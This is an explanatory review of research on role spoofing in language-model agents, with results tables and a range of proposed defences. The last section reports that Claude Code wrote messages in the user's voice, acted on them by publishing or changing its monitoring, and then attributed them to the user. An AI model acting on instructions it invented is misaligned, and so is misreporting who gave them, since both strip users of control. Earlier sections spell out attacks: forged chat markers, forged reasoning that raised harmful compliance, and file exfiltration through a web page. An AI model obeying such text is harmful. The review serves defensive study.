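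This rule is easy to compute. A language model processes text in layers, each with a mechanism called *attention* that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that two layers are enough. The first layer identifies the role words that come straight after a real opening token, and the second retrieves the most recent one. Commercial models are far larger, yet imitation markers worked on every one that the team tested.

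### The same request from a user and from a stranger

Many tools *escape* the text they return, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't pass for structure. Edelman and colleagues switched this off to test the model rather than the tool's defences. The injected text imitated both the markers and the content of a conversation, so that the tool result seemed to end and the user seemed to ask for something new. Even with escaping off, the tokenizer broke every forged marker into ordinary tokens.

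A model that ignores such a request may have seen through the forgery, or it may be refusing something it would refuse from anybody. The team therefore added a control condition, in which the real user makes the attacker's request once the agent has finished the first task. Dividing the injection's success rate by the control's shows how much of the user's authority the forgery captured. These are the results on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, with over a hundred random pairs of user task and attacker's task for each model:

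| Model | Success when the user asks | Success when a tool result asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error, and the team doubts that the model really favors forged requests over the user's. The ratios do show that for four of the six models, it made little difference whether the request came from the user or was forged.

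Escaping stopped the attack in only one case. AgentDojo normally returns tool results in YAML, a text format for data, and escapes them. With this default, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%. When the team switched to JSON, another data format, and escaped all line breaks and quotation marks, the attack worked on both models, with ratios of 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

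The models refused many AgentDojo requests no matter who made them, so Edelman and colleagues also built a testbed of more ordinary tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, wrote the tasks. Any task could be the user's request in one run and the attacker's in the next, so the agent couldn't tell from the request alone who had sent it. Every task ended in one particular tool call, which made it clear whose request the agent had carried out.

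Here the attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro showed some resistance, with the attack succeeding 72.5% of the time, and it had shown almost none on AgentDojo. Without an attack, all the models decided correctly more than 95% of the time.

These rates are far higher than those in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, but the attackers there had a harder task. Edelman and colleagues tested only whether a model would mistake a stranger for its user, and most of their tasks were ones a user might well request. Some would still do damage if a stranger requested them, such as sending the total of an invoice to an outside account.

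### Asking models who said what

An agent may obey a forged request because it misidentifies the source, or it may identify the source correctly and obey anyway. Better training in the instruction hierarchy could fix the second failure, but it does little for a model that ranks the roles correctly and assigns the text to the wrong one.

Edelman and colleagues tested for mistaken identity by giving models a finished conversation, picking a few words that occurred in it exactly once, and asking whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They ran two versions of this "who said what" test, each with only one kind of misleading cue.

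The version with misleading content combined the text of several consecutive messages from a real conversation into a single message, with no markers in between. A passage that reads like a user's request might therefore sit in the middle of a tool result. A model identifies the passage's source correctly if it looks for the last special token, but not if it judges by content.

The version with fake structure filled every message with random text from the web, so a model could no longer tell user messages from tool messages by their content. The team then surrounded some of this text with imitation markers. They tried several styles of marker on each model and reported the results for the most effective one, so these results are a worst case.

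Every model made mistakes on both versions, but in different proportions. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on fake structure but rarely on misleading content. GPT-5.4 failed more often on misleading content than on fake structure. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they don't reliably show how much any one model relies on each cue.

When the team asked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, where parts of a tool result came from, the models named the wrong source if and only if the part belonged to an injection that fooled them. Their answers about sources thus closely matched their behaviour as agents, which suggests that this kind of attack succeeds because the models fail to recognise the source.

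### Reading the role inside the model

Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without asking the model anything. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from these numbers. Theirs predicts a token's role by computing a weighted sum of the numbers for each role and turning the sums into probabilities, with the same formula a model uses to choose its next token.

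In real conversations, text with a user label also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognise questions and requests rather than the effect of the label. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapping each one in the markers for every role in turn: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the difference the markers made.

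They then tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave tokens from the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role, compared with 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for tokens in the answers. When the researchers deleted all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%, which suggests that the probe had learned more than the effect of markers. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, and the text that had been reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

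One proposed explanation is that the model does not represent "this text has a reasoning label" separately from "this text sounds like reasoning". The label and the style both shift the model's internal representation in the same direction, and the style shifts it more.

That result came from one conversation with one model, and the model was a favourable case. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a plain-language account of the same work, mentions that gpt-oss-20b separates its roles unusually well and that few models have such a distinct representation of reasoning. The result for user text has broader support. The researchers ran 200 conversations through four open models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba. With correct markers, the users' messages scored between 84% and nearly 100% as user text. Inside tool markers, where a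 stranger's email would be, they still scored between 76% and 88%, a drop of at most 12 percentage points.

### Forged reasoning

If a model judges text by its style, an attacker gains the most by copying the style of the model's own reasoning. It makes sense for a model to rely on its earlier reasoning, since otherwise it would have to redo that reasoning at each step. Ye and colleagues had a second model write passages in the style of the target model's private reasoning, ending with the conclusion that a forbidden request was acceptable. They placed these passages in ordinary user messages or on web pages that an agent would read.

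In a test of six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the plain requests and common tricks for getting round safety training succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the average success rate was about 60%, with rates of 17% to 52% within the GPT-5 family and above 80% for the other models. In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outsider. Adding forged reasoning to the instruction raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Without it, the rate was 26% for gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% for every other model.

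The forged arguments probably didn't succeed just because they were persuasive. When the team replaced the plausible reasons with ones that had nothing to do with safety and that no careful reader would accept, the success rate fell only from 63% to 60%.

Style mattered far more. When the second model reworded the passages in ordinary prose but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average reasoning score for the forgeries was 79%, above the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. After the rewording, the forgeries' score fell to 29%, and the probe mostly classed them as user text. Sentence structure accounted for more of the effect than vocabulary. Rewriting only the clipped, fragmentary syntax lowered success on gpt-oss-20b to 26%.

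Ye and colleagues then tested ordinary injections, in which an attacker puts a command in a web page and wants the agent to mistake it for the user's. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions stated a source in plain words, some borrowed message headers from other models' templates, and some were neutral. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the probe's score for the command predicted whether the injection would succeed before the model had written anything. The injection succeeded in 2% of attempts where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and in 70% where it scored the command as most like user text. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed.

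This is good evidence that perceived role and obedience are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because the researchers changed the text in every experiment. A different wording might raise the probe's score and make the command more effective through separate mechanisms. Ruling that out would require changing the internal representation while keeping the text the same.

### What training rewards

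A model that follows the wrong rule must have learned it somewhere. Edelman and colleagues think the cause is that several rules work equally well on normal training data. They make this precise with a small network that can follow any of three rules, depending on its settings. To decide whether a message came from the user or a tool, it computes a score

z = Σ_j a_j [(1 − w) C_j + w r_j]

and answers "user" if z is positive and "tool" if it is negative. The sum runs over the earlier positions j in the text, and the attention weights a_j, which add up to one, determine where the network looks. C_j is a content score. It is positive when the tokens around position j are more typical of users and negative when they are more typical of tools. The value r_j is 1 if the token at position j is the word "user", −1 if it is "tool" and 0 otherwise. The setting w therefore controls the balance between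 content and role words.

Another setting, η, controls how much attention a role word gets when it follows an imitation marker. At η = 0 the network ignores imitations, and at η = 1 it treats them the same as real markers. Edelman and colleagues prove that with w = 1 and η = 0, the network outputs the true role in every conversation up to a fixed length, whatever an attacker inserts. With η = 1, it outputs the latest role after any marker, real or fake.

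If a conversation contains no imitation markers, changing η changes nothing. The network produces exactly the same scores at every setting, so training on such conversations gives it no reason to prefer the safe rule to the gullible one. The three rules differ only under attack:

| Rule | Normal conversation | Misleading content | Fake markers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
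| Trust real and fake markers | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust real markers only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The proof concerns what a network could do, so the team trained a two-layer model to see what one learns. They used an artificial language in which user, tool and model messages tend to contain different tokens, and trained in three stages that imitated the training of a chat model. In the first stage, 90% of the conversations had no markers and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens, just as some of the text on the web is written dialogue. In the second, special tokens marked every message. In the third, half of the conversations contained a message whose content was typical of the wrong role, and the model learned to respond according to the message's true role.

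After the second stage, the model relied on content, attending to the tokens of the preceding message and mostly skipping the role words. Misleading content worked as an attack, but fake markers alone did not. After the third stage, the model resisted misleading content and attended to role words. However, it did not distinguish role words after real markers from those after fake ones, so fake markers began to work. An attack that combined misleading content with fake markers worked both before and after the third stage. Developers who train a model only against injections that sound like the user may therefore be training it to rely more on markers, including imitations.

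Edelman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers, and tested both on the "who said what" task with attacks that neither had seen. The table shows how often each version named the right source:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
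|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other fake markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against one kind of attack barely helped with the other. This agrees with part of the toy result, but it can't confirm the more worrying part, that resistance to content makes a model worse at spotting fake markers, because the original Qwen model already got all of those cases wrong. The last column is somewhat encouraging, since training against a few styles of fake marker gave complete protection against new styles. The team accepts that future models may learn to resist role spoofing from such examples, but warns that adding special cases one by one does not guarantee that a model learns the correct rule.

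### Style, structure and the real token

Ye and colleagues make the strong claim that, to a model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". Edelman and colleagues read this as saying that models judge roles by style alone, and think the explanation is incomplete. In their test with random web text, style gave no information about role, yet models still treated fake markers as real. ChatInject supports their view, since forged markers raised attack success even when the wording stayed the same.

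The two accounts are closer than this suggests. Some of Ye and colleagues' 212 variations used other models' message headers, which are fake structure. They also found that when they shuffled conversations and removed the markers, gpt-oss-20b represented almost anything near the start of the input as system text. A genuine system message that began at the hundredth token scored only about 5%. So their theory is effectively that models infer roles from whatever cues are available, most of which an outsider can fake. Edelman and colleagues add that the mix of cues differs between models and that training against one cue can leave the others in place.

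They disagree more clearly about how much the real special tokens contribute. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* by giving open models pairs of prompts with exactly the same characters, including forged markers in a tool result. The markers were encoded as real special tokens in one prompt and as ordinary tokens in the other. Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens makes the input longer, so they split harmless words elsewhere in the first prompt to add the same number of tokens.

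On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered attack success on InjecAgent by 39 to 66 percentage points. Correct encoding therefore greatly reduces attack success on these models, which Chang and colleagues' experiments could not establish. On Qwen3-8B the reduction was only 8 points, because the model treated the forged message as real based on its text while reasoning. The reduction grew to 50 points when the researchers suppressed the reasoning, so reasoning before acting made the imitation more effective on this model.

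Zhan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every pair, the tuned model responded more strongly to real markers. So training teaches models that special tokens matter, but it doesn't teach them that only special tokens matter.

Edelman and colleagues reply that imitation markers still fool recent models, including closed ones, if the attacker uses them well. Both findings can be true because the attacks differed. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block of text for each model family, containing an instruction and a few markers, while Edelman and colleagues also imitated the content of a conversation. Losing the real tokens weakens one cue, but a convincing imitation of a user may make up for it.

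Encoding can also let real markers through. The Hugging Face option that splits special tokens into ordinary ones affects only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 255 of them, the tokens that mark tool results were not declared special, so the option left them whole. An email given to such a model could still contain a real marker for the end of a tool result, and the model would misread what came next even if it followed the correct rule.

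### When instructions conflict openly

Recognising a role is only useful if the model then gives it the right weight. Two other teams studied this by giving models conflicting instructions with genuine markers.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that a system message normally differs from a user message in three ways at once. It comes first, it has a different role marker, and its text often identifies it as a system message. They varied these separately while keeping the wording of the instructions fixed, and collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. The instructions were harmless, such as which of five naming styles to use in a file.

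Order had a large effect. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won between 72% and 95% of the time. When each had its own message, the first won between 23% and 63% of the time. The role marker's effect depended on the model family. An operator's instruction at the start of the input won at most 17% of its conflicts with later messages on Qwen 3, and at most 42% on Qwen 3.5. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, it won 63% and 76%, which is consistent with OpenAI having trained them on an explicit ranking of roles.

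In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when the same words, with a plain-text label, opened a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. This may have little to do with authority, since the templates also put tool descriptions in the system message and the models may overlook the instruction among them. The difference disappeared in tasks without tools. A plain-text label can therefore be as effective as a real role marker. At most 3% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged about it.

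*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. It measured how often a model followed the system message over the user, then subtracted how often the model chose the same instruction when both were in the user message. A positive difference means the system role adds authority. The difference was 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 20 for gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Gemma model. It was negative for two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, which were less likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system message.

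Llama-3.1-8B was the extreme case, following the system message in only 10% of conflicts. A probe of its internal state before it began to answer predicted which message it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a guess based on the type of conflict and the style of the two messages. Edelman and colleagues take this as a sign that models hold beliefs about where instructions come from. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the probe learned to predict which message the model would follow, not where the messages came from.

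Unlike Ye and colleagues, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also changed the model's internal state directly. Pushing it in a direction derived from several probes raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. However, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience only to about 16%. A probe can therefore be accurate even when its direction has little influence on what the model does. Ye and colleagues' probes may have the same limitation, and the only evidence against this is their link with attack success.

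### Newer models

Ye and colleagues worked mainly with models from 2025. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapts their probe and tests it on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The adapted probe measures how much a passage resembles system text, whereas the original injection experiments looked at user text and reasoning. For each model, Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless texts, and calculated the chance that a random injection would score higher than a random harmless text. A result of 50% would be no better than guessing. On the Qwen model, the chance was 82% for successful injections and 63% for failed ones. On Gemma, the figures were closer, at 80% and 76%.

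The link between perceived role and attack success therefore holds on newer models, although perceived role is not the best predictor. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task to the injected text reached 95% and 89% for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B that does not fit the idea of mistaken identity. In 47% of the 634 cases where a probe detected that the model had read an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

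The most recent contrary evidence is *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect information about authority that software adds to their input. Each document arrives under a header that shows its source and whether the software has authenticated it. The researchers added either a false header at the top of the document's own text or a false statement that the agent had the necessary permission. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models never acted on either forgery in 15 runs of each. Other models did worse, and DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the false permission in 9 of 15 runs.

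With only fifteen runs, the true rate for the six resistant models could be as high as 18%. But Edelman and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both accepted forgeries most of the time. The most likely reason is that the two sets of tests used different forgeries. In *SudoBench*, a false header competes with a true one directly above it, and nothing imitates the end of a message or a new request from the user.

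In their plain-language account from June 2026, Ye and colleagues say the best closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. The models seem to have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, so they still judge it by style, and Ye and colleagues don't credit the improvement to a better grasp of roles. They think this has a drawback, because a model that can't tell its own reasoning from a forgery has to distrust both. The model is then less likely to act on its own written conclusions, and people who read its reasoning learn less about why it did something.

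## Marking roles where text cannot reach

Every cue that fooled the models in these experiments was something a stranger could write in an email. But the harness tracks which message each token belongs to, and it could give the model that information separately. Alongside the list of token numbers, the model would then receive a second list of equal length with a role number for each token, which the email's sender could not change.

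An ordinary model has no input for the second list, so developers have to change the model. Several teams have done this, mostly with small open models. All of their designs depend on the harness labelling text correctly. If an application pastes an email into the user's message, the email gets the user's label.

### A label on every token

A model first replaces each token number with an *embedding*, a list of several thousand numbers. A token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the operator or a stranger, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text.

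Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave the model a second embedding for the source of each token. There are four of these *role embeddings*: system, user, outside data and the model's own output. If token m has the ordinary embedding e_m and comes from source h_m, the first layer receives

x_m = e_m + s(h_m)

where s(h_m) is the role embedding for that source. Every token of a stranger's email would carry the "data" embedding, including any imitation markers. Special tokens, by contrast, mark only the edges of a message, and Wu and colleagues expected that signal to fade over a long document.

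The four new embeddings add very little to the model's size, but the model has to learn what they mean. The team therefore retrained all the parameters of Llama-2-13B on about 50,000 ordinary tasks. They compared it with a model trained on the same tasks but with only special tokens separating instructions from data. Role embeddings lowered the average success rate of four kinds of injection from 49% to 34%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, hardly changed, from 72.7% to 72.1%.

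The team also trained both versions to ignore example injections. Both then resisted almost all attacks similar to the training examples. When the attacker put the injection at both ends of the data instead of only at the end, role embeddings lowered the attack's success rate from 17% to 10%.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, had less success with role embeddings, finding no consistent improvement across six models. In one, Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but its accuracy fell in later layers to about its level on an ordinary model. The added signal seemed to fade as the text passed through the network.

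ASIDE, their alternative, rotates the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instructions unchanged. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

A rotation preserves the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them, so similar embeddings stay similar. It adds no parameters, but the team had to retrain the whole model to use it. This took two to three hours on eight high-end chips, using about 52,000 ordinary tasks and no examples of attacks.

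To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction only in the first case. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. It also lowered the average success rate of injections hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. It helped less when the user was the attacker. The success rate then fell by about nine points on two benchmarks and changed little or not at all on two others.

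There is good evidence that the rotation itself provides the protection. When the team undid it for only the injected words, leaving everything else the same, the model obeyed the injection almost twice as often.

The effect on ordinary ability varied by model. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 63% of legitimate instructions, down from 70%, while Qwen3 8B rose from 59% to 66%. Mistral 7B fell from 45% to 25%, but its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, and the team blamed the drop on an unreliable measure.

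### Gaps and parallel streams

Models also receive a position number for each token, and these numbers normally increase by one. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put a gap in this numbering. If the last token of the system message has position k, the first token of the user's message gets position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. For example, if the system message ends at position 39 and d is 512, the user's message starts at 552. The numbering then continues as usual.

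Wang and colleagues worried that models trained to resist injections had learned to recognise attacks instead of roles. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples of conflicting instructions, then tested it with a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. It refused the user's request 99.8% of the time when this sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, where the model should have obeyed it. Before training, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

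The team therefore trained its other models only on harmless examples and kept the attacks for testing. The models still learned shortcuts, such as treating whatever came first as the instructions. In one test, adding a little filler text before the real instruction lowered a model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

The gap reduced this reliance on shortcuts. It also required less retraining than role embeddings or ASIDE, because Wang and colleagues used about 2,300 examples and adjusted only part of the attention mechanism. The table shows how often each model responded correctly under attack. For the "trained markers" column, the team also adjusted the embeddings of the special tokens that mark roles.

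| Model and attack | Ordinary training | Trained markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first set of attempts to extract the system message | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, second set | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, third set | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, attempts to gain access without a password | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, third set of extraction attempts | 70% | 75% | 92% |
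| Gemma 2 9B, attempts to gain access without a password | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Adjusting the markers made little difference. The gap helped more but was far from a complete defence, and it did slightly worse on one set of attacks. In ordinary use, it lowered Llama's accuracy at checking real passwords only slightly, from 98% to 96% or 97%.

A position number alone doesn't identify a role, since a long system message can also reach position 552. The model has to detect the jump in position numbers. Wang and colleagues tested only one jump, between a system message and a user message, whereas an inbox assistant's conversation may contain dozens of messages from several sources.

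Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, gave each role its own stream of tokens. The streams are like columns in a table, and each row is one step in time. At every step, the model reads a token from each input column and writes a token, or a blank, in each output column. Each column has its own position numbers, and each token also gets a role embedding:

x_(h,t) = e(y_(h,t)) + s_h

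Here y_(h,t) is the token in column h at step t, and s_h is the embedding for that column. The model can use tokens from any column, but only from earlier steps.

This format needs no role markers, because the column shows the role. Software fills the input columns and the model writes only in the output columns, so the model cannot start a user message. But the assistant must be able to read the user's column to answer a question, and text in that column can still mislead it.

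Conversations in this format are rare, so the team used other models to create them from ordinary data. They trained each of two base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, twice: once with separate streams and once with the same data in a single stream. Separate streams lowered the success rate of one set of injections from 76% to 42% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% on Qwen3-4B. But another set of attacks, which tried to extract a secret, still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models.

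Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions about as well with separate streams as with one, and Qwen3-4B followed them better. In a separate experiment on maths, logic and reading, accuracy ranged from 1.1 points lower to 3.4 points higher than with a single stream, and the models finished sooner because they could work while still reading. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and trained on very little data. The security tests also had streams only for the system, the user and the assistant, so the injections arrived in the user's stream. An inbox assistant would need another stream for emails, and these tests don't show how well that would work.

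### Controlling what the model attends to

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) offer an explanation for why role embeddings fade. Models repeatedly rescale their internal numbers, so if the ordinary embeddings grow during training, the added role signal shrinks in comparison. Their design lets the model learn how strong to make the signal. It also adjusts attention at every layer according to each token's source, so that the assistant's tokens attend much less to outside data. They report that almost no injections succeeded on four sets of attacks, while ordinary ability stayed close to that of the original model.

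Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, left all the original parameters unchanged and trained only a set of *gates* on the model's attention. Each layer has dozens of attention units, called heads, which can look for different things. If a head would normally give token j a score of a_j, the gate changes its share of attention to

share_j = G_j exp(a_j) / Σ_i G_i exp(a_i)

where G_j is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the text is trusted. A gate near zero makes the head ignore an email almost completely. Other heads can still read it, so the assistant can summarise the email without following its instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, this required training 18,432 numbers, compared with about 21 billion for ASIDE.

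To test the gates, Shilov and colleagues trained another model to write injections by trial and error. Its best attacks on InjecAgent succeeded 97% of the time against the original gpt-oss-20b and 10% of the time against the version with gates. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rate fell from 99% to 1%. Attackers with full access to the model's internals could still break through, but they needed about three times as much computing power to succeed in half the cases.

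The team also tested ASIDE on gpt-oss-20b and found a problem that the earlier tests had not detected. The table shows scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| ASIDE | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Attention gates | 72.3% | 67.2% |

ASIDE also completed only 10% of users' tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks, because it consistently failed to produce usable tool calls. Shilov and colleagues suspect the cause was the narrow training data, which consisted of single questions and answers. If so, the rotation may not be the problem, and better data could fix the failures. But Wu and colleagues retrained their main model on similar data, so their finding that role embeddings barely reduce performance may not hold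 for agents.

Another way to limit the damage is to leave the model's weights unchanged. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) does this with annotations that an operator can switch on or off for each request. It reports that these lowered the success rate of one set of direct attacks from 50.9% to 8.5%. On the same attacks, ASIDE's version of Llama 3.1 8B had lowered it only from 49.9% to 36.6%.

These designs also need a label for the model's own output. Shilov and colleagues treat it as trusted, along with system and user messages. Zhang and colleagues number the operator 0, the assistant 1, the user 2 and outside data 3. OpenAI's rules give assistant messages no authority. If the inbox assistant repeats an email's instruction in its own words, the copy gets the assistant's label and is no longer marked as outside text.

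### The missing test

Edelman and colleagues object that the papers on role embeddings, position gaps and parallel streams did not test against forged special tokens. The omission is serious because a role signal that text can't imitate should be most useful against that attack. Nobody appears to have published such a test since.

Wu and colleagues came close with one of their four attacks, which adds a fake answer to the data, followed by a plain-text label and a new instruction, so that the original task seems to be over. This attack succeeded 93% of the time against the model with special tokens and 60% against the one with role embeddings. When Zverev and colleagues ran a similar test on the same base model with their own training setup, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time against role embeddings and about 62% against ASIDE.

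So even when every token had the correct label, simple imitations of a conversation usually worked on this model. As in Edelman and colleagues' small network, training may not favour the safe rule of relying on the label. If the label and the style of the text always agree in training, a model can do well by following either one.

### Checking the model against the record

Software can also leave the model unchanged and check whether it has misread a message. The harness has a record of every message's true role, and a linear probe, like the ones that revealed role confusion, can estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. The software can raise an alarm when the two roles differ, such as when the probe classifies part of an email as user text.

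Edelman and colleagues also found such mistakes by asking the model directly who sent a passage, but this was slow, and an attacker could defeat it by telling the model how to answer. When told how to answer, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of the injections, so nearly all of them escaped detection, and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed only 25%. A probe flagged all the same injections on both models.

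To train the probe, the team generated conversations that used each model's real special tokens but filled the messages with random tokens, typically about 40 per message. They ran the conversations through the model and recorded its activations at every layer. The probe was trained on 16 tokens from each of about 87,000 conversations to predict whether a token was in a tool result or in a message from the user or assistant.

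Random text doesn't indicate who wrote it, so the probe had to learn how the model represents the role itself. It needed no examples of attacks. When an injection causes the model to misattribute part of a tool result to the user, the model represents that part much as it would a real user message, and the probe can detect this.

The probe scores every token in a tool result, and the software uses the highest score. So an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text, as they could if the software used the average.

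If the inbox assistant reads 500 emails a day, a false positive rate of 1% means five false alarms a day, so Edelman and colleagues compared detectors only at rates below 1%. They used 2,156 clean conversations and several thousand with injections, keeping only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. On both models, the probe could catch more than 99% of the injections with no false alarms.

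The team also trained more than 100 probes for each model on single passages instead of conversations, the method Ye and colleagues had used, but even the best did much worse. Probes trained on real examples of injections also did much worse, especially when those examples contained no forged markers.

The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 conversations, but the true rate could still be about 0.14%, or roughly two false alarms every three days for this inbox. Most of the clean conversations came from the team's own simulated tasks, so real email might cause more false alarms. The instruction that defeated direct questioning was not designed to fool the probe, so it is a weak test of how well the probe would work against an attacker who knew about the probe.

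The probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so in practice the company running the model has to operate it. This seems feasible, since Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

A more basic limit is that role probes can detect only role spoofing. A hidden sentence in a CV might lead a model to approve the candidate even when the model correctly identifies the sentence as part of the CV, and the probe would then have nothing to detect. The probe would also miss the inbox assistant's false claim that the user approved a reply, because the assistant wrote that claim and the model assigns it the correct role.

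## When the model writes the user's turn itself

If the inbox assistant writes that the user has approved a reply, it should at least treat that sentence as its own when it reads it later. In 2026, several people reported that Claude Code, with no attacker involved, sometimes wrote messages in the user's voice and then acted on them as if the user had sent them.

### What users saw

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from late January. In one, Dwyer asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that the message had come from Dwyer, then fixed the typos and published the article again.

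In the other case, the agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered itself with "That's enough, thanks!" In the same answer, it picked out a good fare and promised, in Dwyer's voice, to check the remaining routes by hand.

Neither case caused lasting harm. But Dwyer was running coding agents with their permission prompts turned off, so an invented instruction was enough to publish an article. The typo case is better evidence of role confusion, because the agent named the wrong author when Dwyer asked. In the flight case, the model may just have written a likely next line and stopped.

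*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) collects similar cases from other people. On Reddit, a user showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then claiming that the user had given the order. Another user shared a transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval to save the changes.

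*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (Young, 2026) describes a case where the invented user message had a visible label. Young and a colleague had left Claude Code to monitor training runs in a loop. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

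Someone who replied to Young had seen something similar in late March. Claude Code had asked whether to commit some changes and whether to update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that it reads in later sessions. A notice then arrived that a background agent had finished an experiment. The next message answered yes to both questions and specified a new default for future experiments. Claude Code began to act on it, but the user interrupted. When the user said they hadn't typed the message, Claude Code agreed and dropped the matter. It may just have accepted the user's word, so its agreement doesn't show that it could tell who wrote the message.

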